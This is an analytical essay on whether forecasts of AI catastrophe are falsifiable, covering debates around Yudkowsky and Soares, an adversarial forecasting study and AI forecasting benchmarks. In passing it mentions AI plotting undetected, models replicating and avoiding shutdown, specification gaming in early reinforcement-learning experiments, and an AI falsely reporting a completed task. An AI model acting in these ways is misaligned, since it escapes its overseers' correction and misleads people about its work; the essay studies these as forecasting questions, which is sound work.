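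Most evidence about AI is already known by the time it appears in a book. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, when people knew that chatbots were usually friendly and sometimes alarming. This evidence can still be useful to them, but readers have to work out how likely such chatbots would have seemed under the theory in, say, 2015. Theories stated in words rather than numbers leave a lot of room for disagreement about that.

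### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

Matthew Barnett made an early version of the charge in 2024, in a comment on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, which announced how the institute planned to address the public. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%. He complained that MIRI's researchers rarely made novel predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe, and argued that a model of the world good enough to justify great confidence in doom should also predict earlier events that would help other people check it.

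In their 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that has been tested on something. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a murderous superintelligence as evidence, but say that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable." Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about alignment long before language models existed. According to Barnett and colleagues, the two neither anticipated these models nor predicted that AI this capable would be easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theories had always been compatible with the new evidence. Barnett and colleagues think that either the two reinterpreted their old claims or the claims had always been too vague to fail. They compare the result to theology, and say that even belief in a flat Earth is different because it at least starts from observations.

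These complaints do not entirely fit together. Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch AIs plotting, and that this rarely happens. If so, the theory made a prediction and did badly, which an unfalsifiable theory cannot do. Their case makes more sense as Popper's complaint about Marxism than as his complaint about Adler, but then it depends on what Yudkowsky and Soares used to say. A participant in the 2024 discussion said that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving program, had mocked approaches based on neural networks, and had played down the importance of computing power. The participant added that MIRI's old stories about machines granting wishes in disastrous ways had been quietly forgotten once language models mostly did what people wanted.

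If the participant described the old claims correctly, those claims failed. But most of them were about how people would build AI, while the core claim is about what goals it would have. How much the failures should lower confidence in the core claim depends on how heavily it relied on the other claims, as in the table above.

S.K. replied to the historical complaint by saying that nobody knows of a goal that people could safely give a superintelligence. This restates the theory without showing that it had predicted anything. Elsewhere in the reply, S.K. comes closer to saying what would refute the theory, arguing that anyone who rejects it has to show that immensely powerful AI is impossible, that people can align it by testing weaker systems, or that alignment carries over easily from weak systems to strong ones. Present-day evidence can already help test the last two claims.

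One commenter on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that the dangerous behaviours may not show up until AI is very capable, and that it is silly to answer a logical argument by saying that there is no empirical evidence. Logic can show that an argument is valid, but its premises may still need empirical evidence. For example, the premise that training gives AIs unintended goals is a claim about the world, so logic alone cannot establish it.

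Another commenter called the essay's focus on alien preferences a red herring, since a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. Someone replied that this was a new argument, not Yudkowsky and Soares's. Both were right, and the new argument may be better, but its supporters cannot claim credit for predictions that followed only from the old one.

Commenters also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky deserves credit for predicting how language models would misbehave, for example by finding ways to score well without doing what their developers wanted. One commenter pointed out that researchers had seen this long before. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received rewards for moving towards a goal and no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot meant to follow a track shuttled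 back and forth along one straight stretch. Saying in advance that much more capable systems would have the same fault, despite their makers' efforts to prevent it, would still have been a real prediction. But the researchers who built the bicycle program might have made the same prediction without any theory that AI would lead to catastrophe.

### Predicting the end without the middle

Barnett reported that Yudkowsky answers the charge by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett called this a cop-out, because forecasts usually get worse as they reach further ahead. Others in the discussion under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* gave counterexamples. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say exactly when. People also know that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human, even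 though they can't predict its moves.

These examples show that Yudkowsky's answer can be right in principle. But people can predict that the atom will decay because they have watched many other atoms decay, and that Stockfish will win because chess programs have won many other games. When nobody can test the intermediate steps, confidence about the endpoint has to come from similar cases. MIRI's similar cases are mainly evolution and the rise of humans over other species, and these are few and contested. Barnett similarly objected that we have good reasons to expect a chemical reaction to settle into a known state but no comparable reasons for AI. He also objected that the chess comparison assumes a single contest between humanity and an AI that wants to win.

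Another participant gave a more modest version of the defence. Leonardo da Vinci could tell that flying machines were possible because birds fly, even though he knew none of the steps towards building one. Human intelligence similarly suggests that greater intelligence is possible, and the participant thought this was enough to justify caution. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he objected to going from there to a probability above 80%.

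Another participant argued that MIRI's growing confidence showed its view was testable. If events had made the researchers more confident, then by the conservation of expected evidence, different events would have made them less so. The reply was that people can also change their minds by thinking, as mathematicians do. Someone sympathetic to MIRI then listed things that had made them more worried, such as seeing other people defend plans with obvious flaws, and predicted from this that there will continue to be no clear theory of alignment. This prediction can be tested before any disaster, but it doesn't distinguish MIRI's view from that of Barnett and colleagues. They could accept it too, because they think companies have been making AI safer by fixing one problem after another without such a theory.

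### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, thinks cases like this show what is wrong with the charge. He argued about it in 2023 in the comments on a LessWrong post, *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*. The post proposed that AI companies make bold public claims about their ability to control AI, so that a failure would be impossible to deny. A commenter under the pseudonym 1a3orn replied that people who fear AI need not wait for the companies and could make surprising predictions of their own, beyond predicting that everyone will die. 1a3orn thought efforts to do so had largely failed, and took this as a very bad sign.

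Kokotajlo replied that they had been making such predictions for about a decade. They had said that general AI would arrive in our lifetimes, that it would act as an agent rather than a mere tool, and that companies and nations would sacrifice safety in a race to build it. Someone else pointed out that the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had predicted much of this in the 1990s. Kurzweil is an optimist about AI, so the predictions he shared cannot support MIRI's view over his, though they can support it over the view that general AI was centuries away.

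1a3orn mainly criticized MIRI, which, as 1a3orn understood it, put the probability of doom above 99% because of a deep insight into the nature of intelligence. If an understanding of intelligence supports a forecast that tight, 1a3orn argued, "it should also give you some tight predictions before then." Similarly, someone who warns that an asteroid will hit the Earth should be able to say where in the sky to look for it before everyone moves into bunkers. 1a3orn added that anyone who had not insisted on such early predictions would have sold all their possessions for one false prophet after another.

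Kokotajlo preferred the example of a dog sitting in a burning room. People who say that the fire will grow and kill the dog have made plenty of testable predictions against anyone who thinks the fire will go out, but none against someone who agrees that it will grow and thinks the dog will somehow survive. That person has made none against them either, so could not fairly call their view unfalsifiable. Kokotajlo called the charge a "symmetric weapon", and said that when two theories fit everything so far, people can still compare their assumptions and simplicity.

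In the 2024 discussion, Kokotajlo called falsifiability "a symmetric two-place relation." He meant that calling a theory unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as some rival. Martin Randall, another participant, disagreed. He argued that if Jesus returns tomorrow, that refutes the theory that Jesus will never return, but another day without a return refutes neither that theory nor the theory that Jesus will return some day. Kokotajlo replied that each day without a return is slight evidence against the theory that Jesus will return. The two were using different definitions. Randall, like Popper, asked whether an observation could contradict a theory, while Kokotajlo asked whether it could change the odds between two theories.

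On Randall's definition, the claim that AI will never kill everyone is easier to falsify than the claim that one day it will. But nobody could learn from that refutation, because everyone would be dead. Kokotajlo's definition is more useful for deciding what to believe, and it supports his main point. If two theories have made the same predictions so far, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the lack of a test is no reason to prefer either.

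However, a ratio of 1 does not justify the 99% confidence that 1a3orn was objecting to. Someone who starts at 10% needs evidence or arguments that favour doom by about 890 to 1 to reach 99%. If no observation so far favours one theory over the other, that support has to come entirely from arguments, or the person must have been almost certain to begin with. The objection applies equally to someone who is almost certain that AI is safe, but it has much less force against someone who puts the risk at 10%.

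Kokotajlo did think the charge was useful for judging people. He contrasted fortune-tellers and pundits, who avoid saying anything their audience does not already expect, with good forecasters, who look for disagreements and bet on them. By this standard he rated MIRI above the average intellectual but below some others who worry about AI, and he thought both he and Barnett had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky. Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable.

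Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* applies the charge to probabilities of doom. It argues that neither survival nor extinction would show that a 30% chance of doom was wrong, since the figure allows for both. The essay contrasts such figures with John Graunt's 1662 calculation from London's parish records that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six, which anyone could check. It also notes that a probability of extinction depends on the comparison people choose, such as new technologies going wrong or the arrival of a new kind of intelligence.

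The essay concludes that a claim that cannot be wrong about the world gives us no information about it. This goes too far, because a forecast of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow is informative even though it is compatible with either outcome. A probability of doom rests on premises that other people can dispute, and anyone who gives one is committed to changing it by certain amounts if certain things happen. Greenblatt's written expectations about scheming are an example of such a commitment. The essay's stronger point is that no tested model connects laboratory findings about deception to a probability of extinction. It recommends testing specific claims instead, such as whether a given kind of training produces deceptive behaviour.

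### The same test for the other camps

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis can seem "almost tautological" and that breakthroughs should not count against it. Taken alone, these remarks would invite the same charge. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. But two contradictory claims cannot both be true by definition, so at least one of the worldviews must include a claim that could turn out to be false.

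Their indifference to breakthroughs is reasonable because their prediction is about adoption. They cite an adoption figure that could have counted against them: almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Their longer-term view is harder to test. Asked by the AI 2027 side what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will be much like 2025, but they decline to give scenarios for 2035 or 2045. They also call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction." If organizations handed control to unreliable AI and disaster followed, they could say that people had ignored the prescription.

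Defenders of the claim that AI's risks arise when people deploy it could also protect that claim from contrary evidence. If an AI did serious damage while its developer was still testing it, that would seem to count against the claim, unless the defenders decided that testing inside a company is a kind of deployment.

But they have also made predictions that could clearly fail. One is the prediction about forecasting elections. They argue that forecasting is not like chess, where enormous amounts of calculation give a machine a decisive advantage, and they think good human teams with simple tools already get almost everything they can from the available information. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. "Meaningfully" leaves some room for argument, but a large and repeated advantage for AI would refute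 this prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself recursively. In their joint article with the AI 2027 side, they accept that strong general AI within a decade would refute their view. That is a clear condition with a date, which Yudkowsky and Soares have not given. It will be hard to recognise that this condition has been met, because Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that people may not know, even afterwards, whether someone has built general AI. They plan to turn their project for evaluating AI agents into an early warning system for important thresholds, which could help if both sides agree on the thresholds first.

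The ethics-focused view is harder to test as a whole than in its parts. An audit can show that a particular hiring tool does not discriminate, or that a police force's facial recognition rarely misidentifies people. Critics sometimes object to facial recognition both when it fails, because it leads the police to the wrong person, and when it works, because it lets governments track everyone. Unlike Adler's two explanations, these objections concern different harms, and each has its own evidence. There would be a problem if someone used both outcomes as evidence for a single claim, such as that the technology is unreliable.

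No audit could refute the broader claim that present harms are AI's main danger, because that claim is partly a judgment about what matters most. Its factual premises are easier to test. For example, Richards and colleagues claim that talk of extinction diverts effort from documented harms, which would be false if funding and laws for both tended to grow together. They would also take extinction more seriously if certain observable developments occurred, such as fully automatic chip manufacture. But relying on these checkpoints assumes that an AI could not become dangerous earlier by getting people to do the work, and someone who doubts that will think the test comes too late.

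### Four different faults

The worst fault is to make no prediction at all. Randall found claims that predict nothing in MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, which said that an AI could make money or be charismatic. These claims have held up well, but a chatbot without charisma in 2025 would not have refuted them, because another AI might still have been charismatic. If no event could count against a view, the people who hold it cannot cite events in its favour either.

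A view may make only predictions that nobody could check before the predicted disaster. This may not be its supporters' fault, since some dangers may give no useful warning. Such a view might be true, and waiting for a decisive test could be fatal. But its supporters cannot justify being nearly certain of it. As one participant in the 2023 discussion argued, they may not need certainty, because even a 5% chance that AI kills everyone could be enough reason to slow down.

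Two views that make the same predictions can't be tested against each other, and this is no more the fault of one than of the other. Evidence may still count heavily against other views, as the growth of AI did against the view that general AI was impossible in our lifetimes. People can only choose between the two by comparing arguments or by looking for a question on which their supporters would bet differently.

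Revising a prediction after it fails is different, because the view was tested and did badly. Its supporters may be right to keep their core claim, but they should hold it with less confidence, and the new version should also be open to refutation. Ruthenis's newer claim, that language models have yet to produce even a small new concept, is a retreat from the 2023 prediction, but a model that clearly invented one would refute it.

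## The search for near-term predictions on which the camps differ

A differential prediction is one to which rival worldviews give clearly different probabilities. The camps' long-term forecasts differ, but nobody can check them in time to act on the answer. Settling the dispute sooner requires differential predictions that events will confirm or refute within a few years. In 2023, researchers brought opponents together to look for such predictions, and other researchers tried again in 2025.

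### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how people predict events. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, and neither group persuaded the other much. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before.

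*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the more intensive study that FRI ran in April and May 2023. (The journal Risk Analysis published a version in 2025.) The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, met eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year.

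The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and in video calls where each person had to summarise the other's view. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small convergence came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

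Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the gap, because each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other group stated them. Both groups also expected AI to become very capable. The median chance they gave that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the skeptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The median chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, including outcomes short of extinction, was 30% among the skeptics and 40% among the concerned group. Much of the dispute was therefore about what will happen between roughly 2030 and 2100, and questions that resolve by 2030 can provide only limited evidence about that period.

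Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study thought this might not reflect a taste for such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the concerned group's argument is too weak. This failure is some evidence of weakness, but the skeptics' arguments hardly changed the concerned group's views either, and several members of that group also had good short-term forecasting records.

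### Measuring what an answer is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four into questions for forecasts of about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each person must think catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

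Value of information is how much of one person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. The study's figures follow this formula:

value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p1) + (1 − c) × H(p0)]

Here p is the person's current probability of catastrophe, c is the chance that the answer is yes, and p1 and p0 are the probabilities of catastrophe after a yes and after a no. H measures uncertainty, and is zero for someone who is certain and largest for someone at 50%:

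H(p) = −p × log10(p) − (1 − p) × log10(1 − p)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it did not. Her uncertainty, now 0.2173, would become 0.2575 or 0.1888, an average of 0.2128 when weighted by the probability of each outcome. The value of information is the expected reduction, about 0.0045. Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of her uncertainty, so the answer to the 2030 question is worth about 2% as much to her. Even so, the question would have been one of the concerned group's better ones.

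Value of discrimination is how much the answer would reduce the disagreement between two people on average. The study's best question by this measure was whether METR, which tests advanced AI models and used to be called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find three abilities in leading models by the end of 2030. The models would have to be able to devise effective strategies for replicating on their own, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

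| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To average the two possible gaps, the study combined Blake's and Yael's probabilities for the finding by multiplying their odds and taking the square root, which gives about 22%. The gap would then average 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. The study's own measure uses a logarithmic scale, so that a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than a rise from 15% to 18%. On that scale, the question would close 5.35% of the gap. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, far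 more than any other.

Yael would not expect even this much convergence. By the conservation of expected evidence, Yael cannot expect to become less worried on average, and Blake's estimate hardly moves. Using Yael's 31.5% probability that the abilities will appear, the average gap afterwards is still 22.7 points. Using Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points, because Blake thinks that the abilities will probably not appear and that Yael will then become less worried. The 5% figure is a compromise between Yael's and Blake's forecasts of how Yael's view will change.

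A yes, which would mean that models had demonstrated dangerous abilities, would widen the gap between Blake and Yael to 30 points, so all of the expected convergence comes from a no. The question cannot resolve to no until the end of 2030, though a yes could come at any time. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, but a break-in alone would not settle the question, because a yes requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities.

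People might also interpret a yes differently. One skeptic, James, pointed out that the models might barely have the abilities and need not harm anyone, and that the discovery would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. Some concerned participants said a yes would make them slightly less worried, because it would show that evaluators could catch the problem in time. Others would worry more, because it would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner.

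### Why the two groups wanted different evidence

The table shows each group's median answers to some of the questions. Before they considered any of the questions, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was about 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: catastrophe if it happens |
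|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1.00% |
| An AI intentionally changes or heavily influences an election result | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1.00% |
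| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |
| The US government requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% |

The concerned group already expected very capable AI and most wanted to know whether anyone could align it. A theoretical solution would cut their median estimate to 2% but leave the median skeptic's unchanged, because the skeptics had never based their low estimates on alignment being solved in theory. They doubted that AI would seek power by default and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, so they wanted evidence that an AI had seized power or that a weapon could cause extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues found that theory seldom persuaded the skeptics but a real demonstration could. Evidence that AI had intentionally swung an election would multiply the skeptics' median estimate by ten, though they thought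 this very unlikely.

Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The question is sensible because a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably seen important evidence, but it does not specify what that evidence would be. Each group gave much less weight to a change of mind among the other side's experts.

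Some answers would push people further apart. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would lower that to 15% if the alignment researchers became much less worried and raise it to about 34% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic who put the risk at one in a billion, would not move either way, and thought there was only a 1% chance that the researchers would become much less worried. The most likely answer would therefore widen the gap between the two.

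The questions about testing and economic growth show why a prediction on which the groups differ may not be a crux. The groups gave very different chances that the US government would require testing, 80% and 10%, so the outcome will be considerable evidence about which group understands American policy better. But for the median person in each group, the testing question had zero value of information about catastrophe.

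Economic growth also scored zero with both groups, although it features in many public arguments about AI. More than half of the participants saw no clear connection between growth of 4% and catastrophe. Others thought it could be evidence of higher or lower risk, since AI that boosts the economy is probably more powerful but also controllable enough to be useful. And growth of 4% would not be very surprising, because the American economy grew faster than that in the late 1990s.

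Participants also estimated the probability of growth above 15% in a single year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, but learning the answer would probably have widened the disagreement between the two groups. One concerned participant, Xander, would have found such a year reassuring if people survived it, because AI powerful enough to produce that growth would have existed without killing everyone.

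The study may have understated how much evidence could change people's minds. Ten minutes is not long to think about a question, and some questions were poorly worded. For example, both groups cared whether AIs with different aims would tend to seek the same kinds of power, but a question about published demonstrations of this scored zero because participants thought researchers could easily produce some. The study also tested each question separately. People might change their minds far more if evaluators found dangerous AI abilities, an AI swung an election and major powers went to war than if only one of these happened.

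Part of the result was unavoidable. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because if they expected a higher chance, their estimate would already be above 0.1%. They therefore couldn't expect any question to be likely to bring them close to someone at 25%.

### A workshop with nothing to bet on

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. The participants included Kapoor, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027. They looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. That November the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Carlini drafted.

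The statement shows why they had failed. Its central concept is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper, and can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans. Before strong AGI, both sides expect AI to be a normal technology that spreads through the economy fairly gradually. If someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, they expect the world to stop being normal. They disagree about whether anyone will do so in that time. The AI 2027 side thinks it more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a laboratory cannot produce strong AGI by enlarging its models, because building it will require long experience in the real world, which will limit the pace.

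Their expectations about AI tests also overlap. Everyone thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat experts on all the benchmarks that companies had used for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Everyone also thought that AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. Neither side would therefore be much surprised if AI mastered every benchmark and then falsely reported having booked a flight. But they would interpret the benchmark scores differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor measures of real work and expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while the AI 2027 side treats some tests of AI research as important evidence that automation is near.

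Waiting will test the two views, but only weakly for some years. In late 2025 the three AI 2027 authors who signed the statement gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Suppose someone on the AI 2027 side puts the chance that strong AGI will not exist by 2029 at 55%, and someone on the normal-technology side puts it at 98%. If strong AGI is absent in 2029, that would favour the normal-technology view by only about 1.8 to 1, whereas its arrival by then would favour the AI 2027 view by more than 20 to 1.

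### A prediction that both sides got wrong

The joint statement also predicted that in early 2029 "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science." The mathematical and cryptographic results of 2026 contradicted this within a year.

One could defend the prediction by questioning whether AI made those discoveries independently, but the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not affect the discoveries in cryptography and on other mathematical problems. OpenAI used a strategy that two human mathematicians had developed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also alleged that the company had learned of his progress with a colleague and adopted their method for the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this and said that its model had solved a related problem by completely different means.

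Another defence is that a precisely stated mathematical problem is easier for AI than open-ended science. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced when given open-ended research. This supports a narrower prediction about research in which nobody supplies the question or an easy way to check the answer. The joint statement did not make that distinction, and its prediction was wrong as written.

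An error that two views share equally does not change the odds between them. If each side had given a 10% chance to such discoveries by early 2029, the likelihood ratio would be 1, however large the error. Both sides lose probability only to views that did better. If a third view had given the discoveries a 60% chance and all three had started with equal probability, the third would rise from 33% to 75% and the other two would fall to 12.5% each.

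But the two sides were wrong to different degrees. The AI 2027 side agreed with this part of the statement "only barely". If they gave the discoveries a 45% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor gave them 10%, the results favour the AI 2027 view by 4.5 to 1, even though both sides signed the same sentence. The true figures are unknown, but with 25% to 45% on one side and 5% to 25% on the other, the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 9. "Barely" also covered several claims at once, including the claim that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. It seems to fit Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median date for strong AGI was 2030, better than Eli Lifland, whose median was 2035. If each person had published a probability for each claim, readers could now work out whose forecasts were further off.

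In a similar case from the 2023 study, the concerned group gave a median 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the skeptics gave 20%. If the results of 2026 meet the question's conditions, an event that both groups thought unlikely has happened, and the concerned group's forecast was further off. That would make little difference to either group's views on catastrophe. The answer had no value of information for the median skeptic, and the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was slightly lower if the answer was yes than if it was no.

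Narayanan and Kapoor can say that they were wrong about capability but not about impact. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, before the discoveries, explained that they expected slow effects even if capabilities kept improving quickly. On that account, the claim about scientific discovery was an auxiliary assumption, and the discoveries barely weaken the core claim about slow effects. They weaken the argument for easy control more, because it partly depends on AI not being much more capable than people who use it as a tool.

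In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that recursively improves itself. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had presented the framework as holding even if AI began to improve itself, though they admitted they would then be more likely to be wrong. The newer wording makes the view easier to test. It also brings the two sides closer to agreeing that self-improvement is a crux, as Alexander had always treated it.

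### What adoption can show

The joint statement also makes figures on how businesses use AI less useful as a test, although they might be a better one than mathematics if Narayanan and Kapoor's core claim is about impact. Both sides expect companies to hand over tasks slowly until strong AGI arrives, as they become convinced that the systems are reliable and build what they need to use them. If slow adoption in a given year had a probability of 0.9 on the normal-technology view and 0.8 on the AI 2027 view, observing it would favour the former by only about 1.1 to 1.

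Slow adoption is stronger evidence against the view that AI will transform the economy as soon as it is capable enough. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this view to many heads of AI companies, some of whom predict a century of progress in the next few years. Fast adoption before strong AGI would be evidence against the views of both sides of the joint statement.

Even rapid growth in use would need careful interpretation. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that use of ChatGPT's neglected reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose them automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a good example of the gap between a model and a product. It also shows that a delay of nearly a year can end quickly when one company can remove its cause. Other causes are harder to remove. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology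 despite the large and obvious costs. The most informative figures would therefore measure how fast organisations change their work after capable products become available, not how many people have tried a chatbot.

### Can AI predict better than people?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, and their opponents reject this. Narayanan and Kapoor think good teams with simple tools are already close to the "irreducible error", the uncertainty that remains however well someone uses the available information. Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to expect human skill to be near that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability is not fixed, because it depends on people's mastery of their tools rather than on biology.

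Superforecasters' lead over AI systems has shrunk quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares the two using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so FRI projected that they would catch up in late 2026.

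AI systems may have matched superforecasters a few months early. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. However, FRI had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. FRI says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

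Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's score against the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well. The score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. Their remaining lead is far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually, but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

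AI did slightly better in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

Alexander had gone further in July in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which describes a company founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. A story like this is weak evidence by itself, because many people try to beat prediction markets and those who lose money are less likely to be written about.

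Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown, so some systems may mostly be copying the market. Dominus (2026) tested this with ForecastBench's data and found that, after correcting for the number of forecasters tested, none of the 527 had beaten the market price they received. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

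This weakens both the claim that AI has learned to forecast on its own and the claim that superforecasters have a clear advantage on these questions. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect equal performance if markets, experts and AI systems were all close to the irreducible error. But performance would also be equal if AI were overtaking people and had only just caught up. Equal performance in 2026 therefore does not refute their prediction, but supports it only weakly.

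The next few years should be more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that Narayanan and Kapoor give a 10% chance that AI will have a clear lead over human teams on fresh questions by 2028, and Alexander gives 60%. A clear lead would then favour Alexander's view of forecasting by 6 to 1, and its absence would favour theirs by 2.25 to 1. FRI planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would remove one weakness of the comparison.

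The two sides should first agree on which tools the humans may use. Narayanan and Kapoor say that advances in AI will often improve human performance too. If a human team may consult the best AI system, the team can repeat that system's forecasts and will never fall far behind. The prediction is testable only if "simple automated tools" excludes the AI systems the humans are competing against.

Even a clear AI lead in forecasting would be weak evidence about extinction. In 2023, the concerned group's median chance that AI would reach the study's standard of forecasting skill by 2030 was 33%, and the skeptics' was 19%. Learning whether AI had reached that standard would have no value of information about catastrophe for the median skeptic, and 0.2% of the value of a perfect oracle for the median concerned participant.

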